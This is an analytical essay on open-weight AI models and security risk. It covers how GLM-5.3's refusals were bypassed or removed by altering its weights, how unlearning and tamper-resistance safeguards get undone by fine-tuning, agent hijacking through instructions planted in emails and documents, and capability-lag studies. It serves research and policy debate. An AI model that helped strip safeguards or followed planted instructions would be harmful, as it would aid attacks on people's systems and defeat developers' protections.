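GLM-5.3 usually refuses if someone asks it outright to attack a critical system. Anthropic tried three simple ways to get around these refusals in a simulated environment, 50 times each, and they worked 64%, 92% and 100% of the time. With only 50 tries, the true rate for the weakest technique could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 76%. But an attacker can keep trying, so the refusals would offer little protection even at the lowest of these rates.

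The researchers also altered the weights to remove the model's refusals. Vonk reports that the computing cost a few thousand dollars, and that Anthropic thought an experienced team could do it for about a quarter as much. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. As with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse fewer hacking requests, the model already had the ability, and only its refusals kept users from it.

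Fasano and colleagues correctly write that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. But two of the three techniques need a kind of control over the model that Anthropic's API does not give customers, so they did not test Claude's ability to resist them. The comparison shows how much protection comes from keeping the weights private. It is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic trained its model to refuse more reliably than Zhipu did, because only the 64% technique provides direct evidence of that.

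Anthropic competes with Zhipu and keeps all its own weights private, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that an open rival is dangerous. However, anyone with the hardware can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests, which they cannot do for Mythos Preview. The exact bypass rates come from Anthropic alone, but other evaluations support the conclusion that GLM-5.3's refusals are weak. Irregular tested the version that Zhipu officially released and found that it refused none of 13 attack scenarios. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) described the previous model's safeguards and security as "mixed".

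Anthropic also wrote that Zhipu had released the model "without meaningful safeguards", and did not mention that Zhipu had spent two weeks on them. Vonk thinks both accounts could be true, because whatever Zhipu added in those two weeks turned out to be removable. If so, delaying the release longer for more refusal training would not have helped much. Zhipu would have had to use the time to add something harder to remove.

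The more a model can do without its refusals, the more it matters if they are weak. One of Anthropic's researchers set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour of their own time on the task. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware and can't run on a casual user's laptop, but anyone can rent such hardware by the hour.

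### Testing the worst version before release

A developer that publishes weights has to assess both the model it releases and what other people could turn that model into. OpenAI tried to do this for gpt-oss, as Eric Wallace and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They acted as a well-funded attacker would and trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible at creating biological threats and at hacking. They let the biology version search the web, since a real attacker could do so.

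Even these versions did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. The margin was sometimes narrow. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model, according to Zhang, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase open models' biological abilities but would not advance them substantially, and OpenAI released it.

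This is a much better basis for a decision than testing the model as released, which would mostly have measured OpenAI's own refusal training. It also starts from the realistic assumption that the refusals will fail. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, but it also knew more about training the model than almost any attacker would.

The weakness is the comparison with models that are already public. Kapoor and colleagues recommend this marginal risk approach, and it makes sense for a single release, but the baseline rises over many releases. If an increase of two percentage points over the best existing open model doesn't count as substantial, ten successive releases can add 20 points without any one of them causing alarm. A fixed limit on open models' capabilities would prevent this, although someone would have to decide where to set it.

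Attackers in 2027 will have better training methods and better tools to connect to gpt-oss than OpenAI had when it tested the model in 2025. A developer can retest a closed model each year and withdraw it if the result changes, but OpenAI can't withdraw weights it has already published.

Zhang argues that such tests of resistance to tampering mean little unless the developer states which attackers the safeguard is meant to stop. He lists six things to specify about an attacker, including technical skill, knowledge of the subject, money and time. A safeguard that takes a specialist a month to remove might stop a lone teenager but not a criminal gang.

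### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from enormous amounts of text. If the developer removes dangerous material from that text, the model doesn't learn it, and an attacker can't get it by stripping away the model's refusals. The attacker has to teach the model the subject instead.

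Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text relevant to biological weapons. To find that text, they searched for suspicious terms, then used a classifier to examine the documents that might be dangerous more closely. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

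The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subject than the unfiltered ones and did as well on unrelated tests. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, the equivalent of about two thousand books. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

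This is probably the best result so far for any safeguard meant to survive publication. The number of steps also understates the difficulty for an attacker, because restoring missing knowledge requires a large collection of the right material, in addition to the weights and modest computing that are enough to restore refused answers. People who can assemble such a collection may already have much of the expertise they would want from the model.

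There are several reasons not to rely on filtering. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, so an attacker with the right documents may not need to retrain the model. The researchers also tested the models with exam-style questions, which can show that a model lacks knowledge but are a poor guide to whether it could help someone in a laboratory. The models were also small; Amazon's Ergo has about 160 times as many parameters.

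A model's size may affect how well filtering works, because larger models tend to need fewer examples to learn something. If a training set contains a million dangerous documents and the filter catches 99% of them, the model will still train on 10,000. A large model might learn much more from those than a small one would. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need stricter filters. A stricter filter would also remove more harmless text, and the filter in *Deep Ignorance* already removed some. The developer may not discover a filtering mistake until training ends, and correcting it could mean starting again.

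A model may also be able to infer information that was filtered out of its training data. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models pieced together facts that no single document in their training data stated. If a dangerous conclusion follows from combining several harmless papers, developers have no obvious document to filter out.

Wallace and colleagues found, however, that OpenAI's filtering of the training data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers often don't publish how much they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt succeeded and another failed. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that removing a whole area of science or engineering works better than removing a narrow topic within it. Filtering also does little to instil habits such as politeness or refusing harmful requests, which a model can pick up quickly in later training.

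### Training a model to resist changes

Another approach leaves the knowledge in place, or suppresses it after pretraining, and tries to make the safeguards hard to remove. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues developed one such method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, their program repeatedly copies the model, attacks the copy by fine-tuning it, checks how much of the safeguard is left, and adjusts the original so that the next attack weakens the safeguard less.

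In mathematical terms, the developer looks for weights θ that make the following sum as small as possible:

U(θ) + λ × the average of H(A(θ)) over many simulated attacks A.

U(θ) measures how badly the model does on ordinary tasks. A(θ) is the model after an attack, and H measures how harmful it has become. The number λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance to attack. Ordinary safety training optimizes only the model's behavior before an attack, which is why attacks undo it so easily.

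Tamirisa and colleagues reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, with some loss of general ability. But the training can only prepare a model for attacks that resemble the simulated ones. Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that a safeguard that had seemed durable could fail after small changes to the test. They concluded that even measuring durability is very difficult, and that researchers should claim resistance only to the kinds of attack they have tried.

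Results have been worse for "unlearning", which tries to train dangerous knowledge out of a finished model. Che, Casper and colleagues could undo the leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Apparently, the knowledge was still in the weights and unlearning had only made it harder to reach.

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal "sufficiently onerous". Raising the cost of removal from a few thousand dollars to a few million would stop nearly all attackers from doing it themselves, but a group that can afford it can post the modified weights for everyone else to use for free. To hold, a safeguard therefore has to cost more to remove than the richest group willing to share the result can spend.

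Making safeguards expensive to remove is still useful. It delays the first altered copy, which gives defenders more time to fix their software, though with GLM-5.3 the delay was a matter of days. The few groups that could afford the work might also prefer to keep the result to themselves.

### Putting risky knowledge in a part that can be removed

A developer that filters training data must decide before training whether a model should know about a subject. That is awkward for a company that wants to sell a full version to vetted laboratories and publish a safer one. It could train two models, but that would roughly double the training cost. Some researchers therefore try to train one model that stores the risky knowledge in a separate set of weights.

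In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, a way of doing this. In ordinary training, every example can change any of the model's weights. With gradient routing, the developer reserves some weights for a subject such as virology, and examples labelled as virology can change only those weights. After training, the developer can delete the reserved weights before publishing the model and keep the complete version on its own servers.

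The method can also work despite mistakes in the labels. If a filter misses a virology paper, the model learns from it. With gradient routing, the reserved weights already contain much of what the model knows about virology, so the model tends to use them on the unlabelled paper too, and much of what it learns from the paper is stored in those weights.

Igor Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, tested an improved version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained a small model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. When some labels were wrong, their method achieved a better trade-off than data filtering between removing biology and keeping other knowledge. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a standard unlearning method.

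Unlearning is so easy to undo that even seven times the effort may not be much. The experiment is also weak evidence about a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, where knowledge of biology may be hard to separate from chemistry, medicine and general reasoning. As with filtering, a user could include the missing facts in a request. And anyone who stole the complete version would have all of its knowledge.

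Even so, this approach fits best of the three with the trusted-access programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI already run. A provider could offer the full model to vetted defenders or biologists through its servers and let everyone else download a version without the risky part. The public could then keep a working model through an outage or a government order, but the vetted users would still depend on the provider for the part that mattered most to them.

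### Why hacking is harder to leave out than biology

All three approaches have had most of their success in biology, and there are good reasons to expect worse results for hacking. The material most useful for making a biological weapon is a small, fairly distinct part of science, and few users would notice if a model knew nothing about it. Hacking draws on knowledge of programming, networks and operating systems, which is among the main things people pay for in a model. Finding a flaw also takes the same knowledge as fixing it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

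In Irregular's tests, much of GLM-5.3's success at finding flaws drew on open source code it had memorised. That code is ordinary programming material, so a developer that removed it would have a worse programming model.

Models also learn hacking partly through practice. Axios reported that Zhipu had improved GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.2 completed none of the 100 harder tasks in Anthropic's second test and GLM-5.3 completed 4%, so the practice may have helped, although Zhipu probably changed other things too. A developer that wants a less dangerous open model can leave out this practice without changing the rest of the training data.

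Unfortunately, an attacker can restore a model's hacking ability with further training. A computer can check automatically whether an attack on a test program worked, so a model can practise thousands of times without a person marking its answers. Biology has no equivalent, because somebody has to grow something in a laboratory and wait. Wallace and colleagues used automatically checked hacking problems to train the hacking version of gpt-oss. It still fell short of o3, so practice does not turn every model into an expert, but the models that developers publish now are much better programmers before this practice.

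Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an early test of a compromise, which is to leave some hacking material out of the training data. The model still slightly outscored Claude Fable 5.2 on software engineering, so a developer can apparently omit some of this material and keep a first-rate programming model. But anyone who wants to train the hacking ability back in also starts with a first-rate programming model.

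## How far open models lag, and whether their release helps defenders or attackers more

The best closed models have stayed some months ahead of the best open-weight ones at hacking. During those months, defenders who can use a closed model can try to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a model that finds the same ones. Defenders get much of their protection from this head start, because people can strip the safeguards from a published model within days, as they did with GLM-5.3. The value of the head start depends on how long it lasts and how quickly people repair their software.

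### How to measure the lag

Testers measure capability lag by giving open and closed models the same tasks. For each open model, they find the first closed model that did as well and count the months between the two releases. For example, if that closed model came out in February and the open model in June, the lag is four months.

The measured gap between open and closed models can vary a lot with the choice of tasks. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it scored 98.6% on advanced high school mathematics problems and Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, so the problems were too easy to separate the two models. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6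 on PortBench. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't train their models on it.

CAISI combines its tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If a is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty, the chance of success is

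1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time. Testers can use this method to compare models even if they didn't run every test on every model, though the comparison is less certain when they ran only one or two tests on a model.

### The British study

The most detailed public study of how far open models lag in hacking is one that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking encryption. Eighteen were suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight were for experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

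AISI also let the models attack simulated company networks. One, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, gives the gap between the two releases as 4.3 months. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the study, was about five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

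AISI concluded that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

The institute considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It is also hard to tell why a model stops partway. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going. The networks had no staff defending them, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so both open and closed models would probably do worse against a well-defended company.

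AISI made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated their capabilities. Attackers who do make that effort may be a little closer to the frontier than the study found.

The open models were much cheaper to use, at the prices their developers advertised.

| Work | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One long attempt at a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 |
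| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.28 |

For the price of one long attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts could make up for some of the lag when success depends partly on chance, but not when the model can't do a necessary step at all. The same low prices could let a defender with little money check a lot of code.

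To judge the difference in ability from a lag in months, one also needs to know how fast models are improving. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a leading model can complete tasks 1.8 times as long as a model four months behind it can, and 2.8 times as long as a model seven months behind. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. If progress keeps speeding up, the difference in ability could grow even if open models stay the same number of months behind.

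### Other estimates, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found it similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. Across all subjects, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so the general lag is about six months.

A few weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in the Chrome browser, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The strongest American models managed to run code of their choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not manage it in any.

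On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from below 1% to about 45%. The average is a poor guide to the danger because even one successful attempt is a serious problem for a network's owner.

The testers also turned off the American models' filters to measure their full ability. The public can't do that, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the tests. The scores therefore overstate how much more an ordinary attacker can get from a closed model than from an open one, and for some kinds of attack the open model may already be more useful.

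Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag in hacking differ. CAISI put it about four months behind American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used an index from the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

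| Open model | Tester and subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | About 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | About 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Leading open models since January 2026 | Epoch AI, general ability | 4 on average |

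An open model may show no lag on a particular test. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test based on real security problems, but did less well on other security and programming tests. An attacker needs a model to be good at only one kind of attack, so a cautious defender should plan around the shorter estimates of the lag.

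The lag can also shrink quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 only two months after releasing GLM-5.2, and made it by fine-tuning that model instead of training from scratch. In June the Stimson Center expected an open model to match Mythos within a year of Mythos's announcement. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's tests in less than five months.

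It is hard to predict whether open models will stay this close. In April, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that he expected them to fall further behind in general ability but thought they could stay fairly close in programming, which developers can teach using public code. He guessed that most hacking ability comes from programming skill. However, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Zhipu had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If they are right, a crackdown on distillation could lengthen the lag.

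### What a few months are worth

Suppose that defenders use a new closed model to find many flaws in widely used software, and that every three months users install fixes for half of the flaws that remain. After t months, the share still unfixed is

0.5^(t/3).

40% of the flaws remain after four months, 20% after seven, and 10% after ten. An open model released after four months therefore gives attackers four times as many usable flaws as one released after ten.

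Suppose a company started with 20 of these flaws in its systems, and an attacker with the open model has an independent 10% chance of finding and exploiting each one that remains.

| Lag | Share of flaws unfixed | Flaws left in the company | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40% | 8 | 57% |
| 7 months | 20% | 4 | 34% |
| 10 months | 10% | 2 | 19% |

Without any head start, the company's chance of suffering a break-in would be 88%. Even a four-month lag lowers that chance, but a break-in is still more likely than not.

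How quickly users fix flaws matters at least as much as how far open models lag. If users fixed half of the remaining flaws each month, only 6% would be left after four months. If it took them a year to fix half, 79% would be left after four months and 56% after ten, and a longer lag would help little.

Real repairs are less even than this curve. A browser can update itself within days, while a hospital scanner or a controller in a water plant may run old software for years. The easy flaws will tend to be fixed first, so progress slows. Programmers also keep adding new flaws.

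The head start also goes only to defenders who can use the closed model. A hospital outside Project Glasswing could not use Mythos to search its own systems, so GLM-5.3 may have been the first model of that strength its staff could use on software the hospital had written itself.

### How open models help cyber defenders

That hospital's situation is a good argument for open release. Many organisations have software that no large company will check. If anyone can download a strong model, many more people can search for flaws, including people whom a provider would reject or never hear from. They can also run the model on data they are not willing or allowed to send to a provider, as Hugging Face did with stolen login details.

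Open models can already find many software flaws. SC Media reports that Zhipu used GLM-5.3 to search 269 software projects and found 2,436 flaws, of which it rated 1,097 as medium to high severity. Some were in operating systems and browsers, and some were about 40 years old. Programmers had apparently overlooked the oldest flaws for decades, which suggests that other defenders could find many more, but attackers can run the same search.

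In mid-2026, open models were closer to the frontier in some defensive work than in advanced attacks. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios. But in CAISI's evaluation on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into an attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. A security team could therefore use GLM-5.2 for much of its daily work, while criminals could not yet get the most advanced attacks from it. Defenders lost much of that advantage two months later with GLM-5.3, which was far better at writing attacks.

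A defender who gives a model an intruder's files risks agent hijacking, in which the model follows instructions hidden in a file. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, planted in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open models but not as long as the American closed ones. A team that uses an open model to read hostile material should still limit what the model can do on the team's network.

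Some developers publish tools made mainly for defence. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are open-weight classifiers that check text for harmful content, so a small company can filter its own chatbot without sending conversations to another firm. Google's Gemma Scope helps researchers interpret the internal activity of Google's open Gemma models. In July 2026 Nvidia launched an alliance that develops open models for cyber defence. Attackers can also download a classifier and rephrase their requests until it no longer flags them. But a classifier does not help them write an attack, so publishing one is much less risky than publishing a model like GLM-5.3.

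Lambert made another case for openness in April, when only a few partners could use Mythos. He argued that open models nearly as strong as Mythos would make it easier to judge how dangerous such models are, and that the world could not keep relying on one private company to determine the security of essential infrastructure. The release of GLM-5.3 later supported his first point, because organisations in several countries tested the model without needing Zhipu's permission.

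### How they help cyber attackers

Finding more flaws protects people only if someone fixes them, and some maintainers already could not keep up with the flaws Anthropic was reporting to them. Publishing a strong model brings them more reports, some of them wrong, without adding any maintainers. Models can also help write fixes, but someone has to check that a fix works and doesn't break anything else, and users have to install it.

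A short calculation shows why slow repair favours attackers even when both sides get the same help. Suppose that defenders find a particular flaw at a rate of d per month and attackers at a rate of a per month, and that after defenders find it, a fix takes T months to reach users. The chance that the fix arrives before any attacker finds the flaw is

d/(d + a) × e^(−aT).

The first factor is the chance that defenders find the flaw first, and the second is the chance that attackers then fail to find it while users wait for the fix. If d is 0.3, a is 0.1 and T is two months, the chance of both is 0.75 × 0.82, or 61%.

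If publishing a model doubles the rates at which defenders and attackers find flaws, defenders are still three times as likely to find a flaw first. But attackers are more likely to find it during the two-month wait for a repair, so the chance that defenders find and repair it before attackers find it falls to 0.75 × 0.67, or 50%. Cutting the wait to one month would bring that chance back to 61%. Without faster repairs, defenders would need to find flaws more than seven times as fast as they did originally to reach 61%.

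These rates are invented, and the attackers' rate might have doubled without the release if they already had another model nearly as good. The marginal risk of a release matters because the second model of a given strength helps attackers much less than the first.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what was wrong. In its study of GLM-5.3, Anthropic spent $20.40 producing a working attack for one publicly listed flaw, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), an article from an Argentine web hosting company. At that price, a criminal can afford to attack organisations once too small to be worth the trouble, and a company that takes a month to install updates is in more danger than before.

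The low cost also weakens an argument that Lambert made in April. He estimated that running a model the size of Mythos might take about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $10,000 a day, which he argued would keep most attackers from using it. But an attacker who rents hardware for a few hours, or pays a hosting company for each request, does not have to pay for a whole day. His argument applies better to attackers who want to search a lot of software for unknown flaws, which takes much more computing.

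In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe describes what attackers could do with a model that no provider monitors. They could look for unknown flaws, get help with each stage of a break-in, or fine-tune the model to run long romance and investment scams with little human effort. Saxe thinks the debate should move on from trying to deny attackers access to leading models. Even if he is right that denial will eventually fail, a delay of a few months can be valuable when people use it to fix software.

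Police can sometimes shut down the computers that criminals rely on, and could do the same to a criminal service built on an altered open model. Lawfare reports that Operation Endgame, an international campaign against criminal services, recently took down 106 servers and domains. But some services come back. Police disrupted Bumblebee, a program that installs other malware, in May 2024, and it had reappeared by October. Criminals who lose a server running an open model can load their copy onto another one, whereas a closed provider could ban them from its model.

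For cyber defence, the effect of releasing a strong open model depends a lot on how much vulnerable software has been patched by then. A release soon after the first comparable closed model adds to the danger for people who have not had time to update their software, but one a year later may help defenders more than attackers, particularly defenders who never had access to the closed model.

### Why biology is different

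The argument for openness is weaker for biological weapons, because protecting people from a new virus takes much longer than patching software. Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He thinks defence would take several years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

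If a defence takes two years to develop and distribute, a lag of four to seven months covers less than a third of that time, and a lag of ten months covers less than half. The lag is also less useful because defenders may not know which virus to prepare for until an attack has started.

An open model could help scientists design a vaccine or a treatment. But testing it in people, manufacturing it and distributing it take much of the time, and a better model can't shorten those stages nearly as much. Defences such as better ventilation, stocks of masks, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA work against many threats and can be ready in advance. None of them requires the developer of a leading model to publish its weights.

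Amodei's argument depends on models becoming able to give an attacker real help, and the evidence on that is much less clear than it is for hacking. AISI warns against applying its hacking measurements to other subjects. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 nearly matched Mythos Preview on graduate-level science questions (91.4% to 92.9%) but trailed by more on a harder science test (74.5% to 83.0%). However, a person can know the answers to exam questions and still be unable to grow a virus, and the same may be true of someone relying on a model's advice.

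CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results are evidence of how readily the model refuses, not of how useful it would be to an attacker.

Amodei wants models, whether open or closed, to be tested before release to determine how dangerous they are. That seems right for biological risks, because a great many people could die while waiting for evidence from real attacks.

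### What attackers have done so far

Most documented attacks that involved AI used closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers had pretended to be testing the organisations' defences. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the victims. The most serious recorded break-in by AI agents acting on their own, at Hugging Face, also involved closed models, although OpenAI was running them without the usual safeguards.

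At least one government-linked attack has used an open model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described a malicious program that used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen to write commands for collecting files from infected computers. The team linked the program, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a Russian military hacking group. Qwen played only a small part in the attack, and a competent programmer could have written the same commands in advance.

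The clearest large-scale harm from open models is synthetic child sexual abuse imagery, which people make with altered image models. Open models' lag behind the frontier offers no protection from this harm, because the models people misuse are already good enough and run on ordinary computers.

Closed models have been more capable and more popular than open ones, so one would expect attackers to use them more. Their misuse is also much easier to detect. Anthropic could describe the 2025 attacks because the attackers' requests had passed through its servers. Investigators knew about Qwen because the program contacted it through Hugging Face's servers. If the attackers had run Qwen on their own computer, the investigators might never have learned which model they used. This record therefore doesn't show that closed models are more dangerous than open ones.

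### Lambert's point about GLM-5.3

On 6 October, Lambert observed that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3, which Zhipu had published at the end of August, and that there was little public evidence of any change. He thought the model had reached the level of ability that caused alarm when Anthropic announced Mythos. If the warnings about open models were right, one might have expected a wave of attacks after its release.

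According to Blanco, Lambert concluded that the world would probably have been more or less fine if someone had accidentally released Mythos as an open model. He expected that there would have been more incidents, but that existing trends would have sped up rather than jumped suddenly. He also thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

Lambert acknowledged that he still had a lot to learn about how the security industry works, and that a real answer would take years. Five or six weeks is a short time for an attacker to build a new model into their work, break in somewhere and get caught. Investigators have even less time to identify the model, and they may not be able to identify it at all.

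The lack of reports is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each serious attack with GLM-5.3 had a 5% chance of being publicly traced to the model by 6 October. If there had been ten such attacks, there would still be a 60% chance that none had been traced. It would take about 60 attacks to bring that chance down to about 5%. If each attack had a 50% chance of being traced, five attacks would be enough to bring it that low.

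The silence does count against the most alarming predictions. A disaster that shut down power stations or hospitals in many places would have been obvious, even if nobody knew which model had caused it. Lambert's observation is good evidence that publishing GLM-5.3 did not lead to a catastrophe within weeks. It is much weaker evidence on whether the model caused a modest rise in ransomware and fraud, which would be easy to miss among the attacks that happen anyway.

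Evidence that came out after Lambert's post, such as the October tests by Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute, mostly concerns what GLM-5.3 can do. It can't show how many criminals use the model.

Better evidence would have to come from the victims of attacks. Investigators could record whether the attackers' tools contained a model's name or text typical of its output, and insurers could check whether claims rose after a major open release. Even then, it would be hard to separate an open model's effect from that of closed models released around the same time. Until someone collects such data, supporters and opponents of open release will be arguing mainly from tests of what models can do.

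## Arrangements that reduce dependence without releasing every model

Good evidence on how criminals use open models may take years to collect, but developers have to decide what to do with new models every few months. In the meantime, several proposals would reduce dependence on providers without publishing every model's weights. The table shows which of the four safety tasks each proposal would move from the provider to someone else.

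| Proposal | Tasks that leave the provider's hands | Who takes them on |
|---|---|---|
| Staged open release | Some defence and testing at first, then all four tasks | Vetted partners, then anyone who downloads the model |
| Release decided by tested capability | All four tasks for models that pass, and in some schemes testing for the rest | The public for weaker models, a regulator or evaluation body for stronger ones |
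| Mandatory testing | Testing, and part of the decision to supply or withdraw a model | A government or the testers it approves |
| Outside auditors | Part of testing | Auditors whom the company hires |
| Open models with public or shared funding | All four tasks | Anyone who can run the model |

### Publishing weights in stages

In a staged release, the developer lets a few outsiders use the model, then admits more, and publishes the weights last. Zhipu did this with GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training, according to its Hugging Face page for the model.

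When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. Axios reported that it also offered to scan open source projects for flaws if their maintainers wanted this. Zhipu then widened access before finally releasing the weights. 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates the weights' release to 28 August, but the website noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 25 August.

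A researcher at Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*. The delay set a useful precedent, but two weeks is too short to protect many people. If users fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, as in the earlier example, they will fix about 10% of them in two weeks, and the partners have to find the flaws before users can fix them.

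A three-month delay would give users time to fix half, but it would be a much greater burden on the developer. At the pace of Zhipu's last two releases, a model published after a three-month delay may already have a better successor.

A delay can also give testers time to find a reason not to release the model. Their findings can prevent harm only if the developer is willing to cancel the release, so the developer should decide beforehand which test results would lead it to cancel.

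Zhipu's licence adds little protection after release. According to 凤凰网, it requires a safety review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer GLM-5.3 as a service. That probably covers the largest cloud companies, which serve many customers. It doesn't cover small hosting companies or a criminal who runs the model privately and would ignore the licence anyway.

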